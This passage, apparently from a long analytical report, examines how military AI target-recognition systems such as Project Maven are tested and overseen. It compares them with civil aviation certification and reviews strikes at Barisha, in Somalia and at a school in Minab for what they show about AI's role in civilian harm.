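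It recommended that the Air Force put a general or senior civilian in charge of AI testing, train its testers in AI, and pay for red teams to attack its systems. These are mainly changes in organisation and staffing. Better statistics would not help much if nobody had the authority to delay a system that did badly in tests.

Testing methods have progressed since then. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has developed shared software for testing image classifiers and object detectors, the main kinds of system discussed here. In December 2024 the operational test office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. DARPA's SABER programme is building a red team for the Pentagon as a whole, not specifically for the Air Force. NSPM-11 calls for further test standards, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026).

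The organisation has not kept up. Hegseth halved the operational test office five months after it issued its manual.

### What civil aviation asks for

European rules for large airliners set a much stricter standard of evidence. A failure that could kill a few people on board may occur no more than about once in 10 million flight hours, and one that could destroy the aircraft no more than about once in a billion. Flight tests cannot demonstrate such low rates, because even the first would take about 30 million hours without a failure, or 100 years for 1,000 aircraft that each fly 300 hours a year. Regulators therefore also examine how the developer designed and checked the system.

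The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applied this approach to machine learning in guidance published in 2024. A developer has to define the conditions in which the system will work and show that the training and test data cover them. The developer also has to keep the test data separate from the training data, and check the network again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer. The system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the defined conditions. The more harm a failure could cause, the more evidence the developer has to provide.

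This guidance covers systems that only assist a person, so a runway detector that advised an airline pilot would have to meet it. Under the American directive, the pilot's presence is a reason to skip the highest level of review. The directive requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within them, but it does not require developers to show that their data cover those uses. The missile detector that was right a quarter of the time failed because its data did not cover its intended use.

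An air force could not simply copy the civil rules. Military targets may be disguised, unlike runways. An airline can also avoid conditions for which its aircraft is not approved, but a pilot in a war may not be able to. Software that confuses launchers with lorries cannot achieve error rates of one in 10 million either. The separation of roles would carry over, however. The aviation agency neither builds nor buys the aircraft, so it loses nothing by refusing approval, whereas every official in the Pentagon's senior review works for the department that wants the weapon.

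Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt something similar. Before the Pentagon awards a contract, a company would have to document its training data, the tests performed, suitable uses and known ways the system fails. This documentation would have warned buyers that Maven's early training images came largely from deserts.

### Does a person's approval make up for weak evidence?

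A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that a human is always in the loop. The 2023 directive requires systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to always be in the loop. Nor does it specify how much time a person must have or what information they must see.

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The main worry was that software may propose targets faster than people can confirm them. Six months earlier, the press had linked a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to concerns about the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting.

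The earlier example supports the witnesses, since a reviewer with time to check only 30% of cases left most of the errors in place. Their objection applies most to a headquarters that approves long lists of targets. A pilot who has one suspected launcher to check, a second sensor and a few minutes can do much better, but ten seconds is not enough. For both headquarters and pilots, approval should count as a safeguard only if testers have measured how many errors reviewers catch at the speed they will work in operations.

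To make human approval more meaningful, Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the law to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. This would prevent the fastest rubber-stamping, but volunteers in the 1997 experiment took longer than five seconds on average just to find a launcher among scattered pines. A cue shortens the search, but the pilot still has to judge what the object is.

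A bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would for five years require commanders to confirm AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, except in missile defence. This is promising because two judgements help most when their errors are unrelated. The requirement would achieve little if a second look at the same radar image counted as another source.

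### Field it first or test it first?

Delaying a system has drawbacks that do not appear in a test report. Without recognition software, crews have to find launchers themselves, which they seldom managed in 1991. Even a mediocre system might improve on that and keep pilots further from air defences. Americans for Responsible Innovation favours certification but accepts that autonomy can be essential when jamming cuts the link to an operator.

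Crews also discover things that testers do not think of. CSIS cites Delta, Ukrainian battlefield software that volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map, adding functions as front-line units asked for them. CSIS also argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and that Russia learns from every engagement of the autonomous systems it already uses.

Learning by use depends on finding out whether the machine was right, though, and that is hard to do in war. Aircrews in 1991 reported destroying launchers, but investigators could not confirm any of those reports. If the crews had used them to judge a recognition system, they would have concluded that it worked very well. A pilot who attacks from 40 kilometres away may never learn that the target was a decoy or a fuel lorry.

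A system is also hard to withdraw once people rely on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation observes that programmes gain supporters and that armed forces adapt their methods to the equipment they have. Crews may then have to work around a fault that a developer could have fixed before the contract, as happened with Patriot's misclassifications.

The choice can be put roughly as a sum. Let q be the probability that independent testing would reveal a serious fault, B the benefit of having a sound system earlier, and H the harm that a faulty one would do before anybody noticed. Using the system first is better if

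(1 − q) × B > q × H

If a system has a 20% chance of a serious fault, the harm from a fault would have to be less than four times the benefit of a working system to justify early use. Nobody can measure the harm or the benefit precisely, but the comparison differs greatly between uses. When software only suggests where to look, the harm is small and early use makes sense. When a pilot may attack based on the software's identification, the harm includes the deaths of civilians or friendly troops. An air force already at war, with no other way to find launchers, might reasonably accept a higher risk than one at peace.

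Exercises offer much of the benefit of early use with little of the harm. CSIS recommends starting with them, in surroundings that the United States controls. Crews could fly with the software over real vehicles, decoys and lorries, and the organisers could score every report because they know what is parked where. The results would count as independent evidence if people outside the programme chose the sites and kept the scores.

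Exercises will still miss some failures, so the armed forces also need a way to learn from those that occur later. A Senate committee has approved a repository of failures and near misses, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Records of near misses are particularly valuable because when a pilot rejects a wrong identification and prevents harm, the developers might otherwise never hear of the error.

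## What does the record of use in war show?

Reporters and monitoring groups have reconstructed a few strikes in which recognition software, or a larger system containing it, played a part. Nearly all of this evidence concerns Project Maven, which mainly serves analysts and headquarters, so it applies only indirectly to a pilot looking for launchers. But it shows how people in war act on what the software reports, and how easily outsiders blame the wrong part of a system when a strike goes wrong.

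### What "Maven" covers

The Pentagon introduced Maven's first vision models in December 2017, in Iraq and Syria and at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war. The date comes from Katrina Manson's book. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests over its role, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

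The models later became one part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which staff can also use to plan strikes. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the system a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that the system supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

People use the name "Maven" for both the vision models and the whole system, whose parts fail in different ways. The errors in the table are illustrations.

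| Part | What it does | An error it could make |
|---|---|---|
| Vision models | Find vehicles, people and buildings in images and video | Report a lorry as a launcher |
| Target database | Stores what analysts have recorded about each site | List a building as a barracks years after the troops left |
| Language model | Searches and summarises documents | Leave out a warning |
| Planning software | Suggests and ranks targets, and matches them with weapons | Rank a site highly because its record is wrong |

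More training images would help with the first error but not with the others. Many accounts do not distinguish between these errors. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), a machine-written entry in a register of AI incidents, describes Maven as a single system developed by Palantir and says its "algorithmic recommendations" contributed to a mistaken attack on a school. It does not separate the vision models, which several contractors helped to build, from the database or the planning software.

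### The van at Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

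The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results, so the military has not officially accepted that it harmed civilians in this attack. Maven's role in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

If this account is right, the vision model correctly detected a vehicle, and a test of vehicle detection would count that as a success. But the commander had to decide whether the people inside were fighters, and detecting a vehicle provides almost no evidence about that. Suppose one in 50 vehicles on the roads near a village carries fighters. Even if the software finds every vehicle and never mistakes anything else for one, 49 of every 50 vehicles it reports will carry no fighters.

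The detection may still have contributed to the deaths. Since nobody else had noticed the vehicle, the commander might not have attacked it without the software. A cue also suggests that the object matters, and there was little time to check, since a vehicle moving at 40 kilometres per hour covers 300 metres in 27 seconds. But if the van had been carrying armed men towards the compound, the same cue could have saved the soldiers there.

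Maven was partly responsible for the error if it showed the commander a label such as "enemy vehicle", but not if the label was only "vehicle", which would have left the judgement entirely to people. The published account mentions a detected vehicle, which fits the second possibility better, but the records that could settle the question are not public.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

A single strike can't show whether Maven made attacks more or less dangerous for civilians overall. In November 2026 Airwars tried to find out by comparing American strikes in Somalia before and after the models arrived there. It published the analysis jointly with The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

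Airwars has records of alleged American strikes in Somalia going back to 2007. It took over the monitoring from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in 2019 and spent nine months reviewing the older cases. For each strike it gives a minimum number of civilian deaths, based largely on local reports. The comparison covers the two years up to December 2017 and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation, gives the figures used to calculate the deaths per strike in the table.

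| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and about 19 to the increase in deaths per strike.

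The rise in risk per strike, from one in seven (about nine of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153), is also less certain than it looks. If the true risk had been the same in both periods and strikes were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. The rise in the number of strikes is far too large for chance to explain.

#### What else changed

The American government loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia nine months before Maven arrived. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of the country an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that forces had previously needed near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. According to The Nation, commanders could now attack anyone they considered a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas before, the person also had to pose a threat to the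 United States. Fewer agencies had to vet an attack. According to The Intercept, officers further down the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

These changes could explain the whole increase. The old rules covered about 15 of the 24 months before Maven, and the new ones covered the other nine and all 24 months after it. Looser rules would therefore have produced more strikes and deaths in the second period even without Maven.

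Maven could also have contributed. Its purpose was to find more targets faster, which fits the rise in strikes. Colin Carroll, who led its integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, so commanders may have been quicker to act on what the models found. Unfamiliar terrain is a less likely explanation here than elsewhere, because the first models were trained on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia.

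Airwars found no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is a narrower conclusion than The Intercept's headline suggests. The Intercept says that other factors contributed to the rise. The figures would fit equally well if Maven made strikes more dangerous, made no difference, or made each strike somewhat safer while the new rules more than offset the benefit. They are evidence against any claim that the software brought an obvious fall in civilian deaths.

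Comparing the nine months between March and December 2017 with the period after Maven's arrival would control for the main change of rules, but those nine months contain few strikes. It would be much better to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, under the same rules and against similar targets, but only the Pentagon could do that. The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" for outsiders to establish AI's role in enough cases.

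The military's own casualty figures are little help. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal US Africa Command documents that list seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The command acknowledged no civilian casualties in Somalia for that year. Such gaps may be partly due to how the military decides who counts as a civilian. The Intercept (2019) describes a case in which the military classified a dead man as a terrorist although he apparently had no ties to al-Shabaab.

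### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli war against Iran. An initial American inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible.

Estimates of the death toll differ, partly because some count only children. The Los Angeles Times estimated that 120 children died, and Bloomberg later reported at least 123. Sgourdou (2026), writing for HuffPost Greece, cites a July CNN report that 168 schoolgirls died. Hudson cites Iranian authorities for totals between 155 and more than 175, with pupils and teachers making up most of the dead.

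#### An old record

The most detailed reporting describes a failure to keep records up to date, though critics blamed AI within days. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the Los Angeles Times's findings. The United States had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the entry.

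The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in information. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. CNN also reports that military personnel ignored warnings about old data in the database, which suggests that the problem was not only technical.

A better vision model would not necessarily have helped. A school and a small barracks can look alike from above, and a model that labelled the site "building" would have been right. The important fact, as at Barisha, was how people were using the object, and the software may have had no way to determine this.

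#### The check that nobody may have requested

A different kind of vision software might have caught the mistake. Change detection compares two images of a place taken at different times and marks what differs. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school. Reviewers normally recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request such a comparison if something seems wrong. Military experts told Albergotti it was unclear whether anyone had done so.

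Under this procedure, a reviewer requests the check after becoming suspicious, but an outdated record that matches an outdated picture gives no cause for suspicion. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. Running the comparison automatically for every target would remove that problem, but analysts would have many targets to review, because most sites will have changed in some way over seven years. If the software marked 700 of 1,000 targets and each took an analyst five minutes to look at, the job would take 58 hours, or about three hours for a team of 20. That seems practical for a target list compiled over decades, but less so for a truck that will drive away.

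A new wall would not have proved that the building was a school either, so somebody would have had to consult another source. An internet search could have revealed the school, and even Iranian business listings included it. Some targeting experts now want software to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and refer any discrepancies to a person.

#### How much was Maven to blame?

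Albergotti's sources are former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, and some may want to protect the technology's reputation. But the later findings about the database support the main point. The further claim that AI would have been unlikely to make this error is speculative, because software given only the old image and the old record could easily have made it too.

In September, Bloomberg named the Maven system as part of the failure, along with outdated data and satellite images, according to Kalinin (2026) in the Ukrainian magazine Focus. This need not contradict the earlier reports, because a planning system can quickly turn a wrong database entry into a strike plan without any vision model misreading an image. In that case, "AI-assisted" is a fair description of how the military planned the strike, but it does little to explain why the military chose a school.

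Maven's presence is also weak evidence that it was at fault. If the system supported almost all American strikes in Iran, it would have been involved in almost every mistaken one, whatever the cause. To find out whether it added to the danger, investigators would need to know how this target was handled at each step. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside the Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, but does not report that the school was one of them. Albergotti thinks the site had probably been on a list the military compiled over decades.

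Speed could have contributed less directly. The Wall Street Journal, also cited by The Decoder, counted more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days and warned that human review mechanisms lacked funding. Target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone did it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, when commanders have had time to prepare.

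Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Maven's first director, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting career field had withered so much over two decades of counterterrorism that he could barely find people for it in 2017. An armed force short of trained reviewers may buy software to make up for the shortage, and then have too few people to check the longer target lists that the software makes possible.

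The Pentagon's investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report, says that the results had not been released. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that American lawmakers demanded their release on 13 July.

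### Evidence of benefit

The best-supported benefit is speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said a team of 20 people at Fort Bragg had outperformed the 2,000 who selected targets for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The team used Maven's models and the Maven Smart System. Whitworth also said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, counting targets chosen and targets dismissed. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes both claims.

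Both claims come from Whitworth, the head of an agency that had taken over part of Maven, and he gave no error rate for either. If the 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to look at a picture and reject an obvious mistake, but it is hardly enough to find a newer image and search public listings for a school. The gain in speed is real only to the extent that the decisions are as good as the larger team's, and Whitworth gave no figures comparing them.

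In May 2026 Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the US Air Force's special operations command, told senators that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days in the Iran campaign. Threat intelligence is often classified Top Secret, which keeps it out of most cockpits. The tool, described by Seck (2026) in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, converts the relevant parts to the lower Secret level and sends them to pilots and drone crews. This takes two or three seconds, compared with the 20 to 30 minutes people used to need. Nine people supervise the process instead of handling every message.

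The benefit is easy to believe. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second covers 240 kilometres in 20 minutes and could pass over a missile battery that analysts already know about, whereas in three seconds it covers only 600 metres. However, the tool passes on what other people and sensors have found and does not itself recognise vehicles in images. Its success is evidence that software can make pilots safer, but not that automatic target recognition works.

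Conley said that the command has data to support the claim, but did not give the data or the number of aircraft. Rescued aircraft are hard to count in any case, because a crew that turned away from a battery might have flown past it unharmed. By mid-May, Iranian fire had brought down two American aircraft, an F-15E and an A-10. That small number is consistent with Conley's claim, but weak air defences or cautious flying could also explain it.

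Conley also said that AI tools help analysts work through drone video and other data and pass on in seconds what used to take hours. This use is closer to Maven's original purpose. There is even less evidence that Maven protects civilians. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's summary includes no supporting figures from the company.

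### What remains secret

The number of strikes that involved Maven's models is classified, as are most details of how the models performed. To judge the software, outsiders would need the figures that a good test would produce, broken down by region, and a count of how often people rejected its reports.

Some of the necessary records may not exist. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month, Schuyler Moore of Central Command said that computer vision had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi, and sent the family a letter of condolence.

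When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake, Central Command first replied that there was "no indication" of its use at any point in the targeting. It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because Central Command could hardly rule out the software's use if it could not tell whether the software had been used.

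Complete records might show that recognition had nothing to do with al-Rawi's death. The software could have identified the car correctly while the crew failed to notice a man beside it or misjudged the blast. Investigators would have to separate these possibilities, but they have not usually tried. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, including many of the more than 1,000 that The New York Times obtained, and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target.

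The Pentagon could fix part of this problem cheaply. According to Whitworth, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. If that label stayed attached to a target until the strike, along with the software's version and output, investigators could at least identify which strikes to examine.
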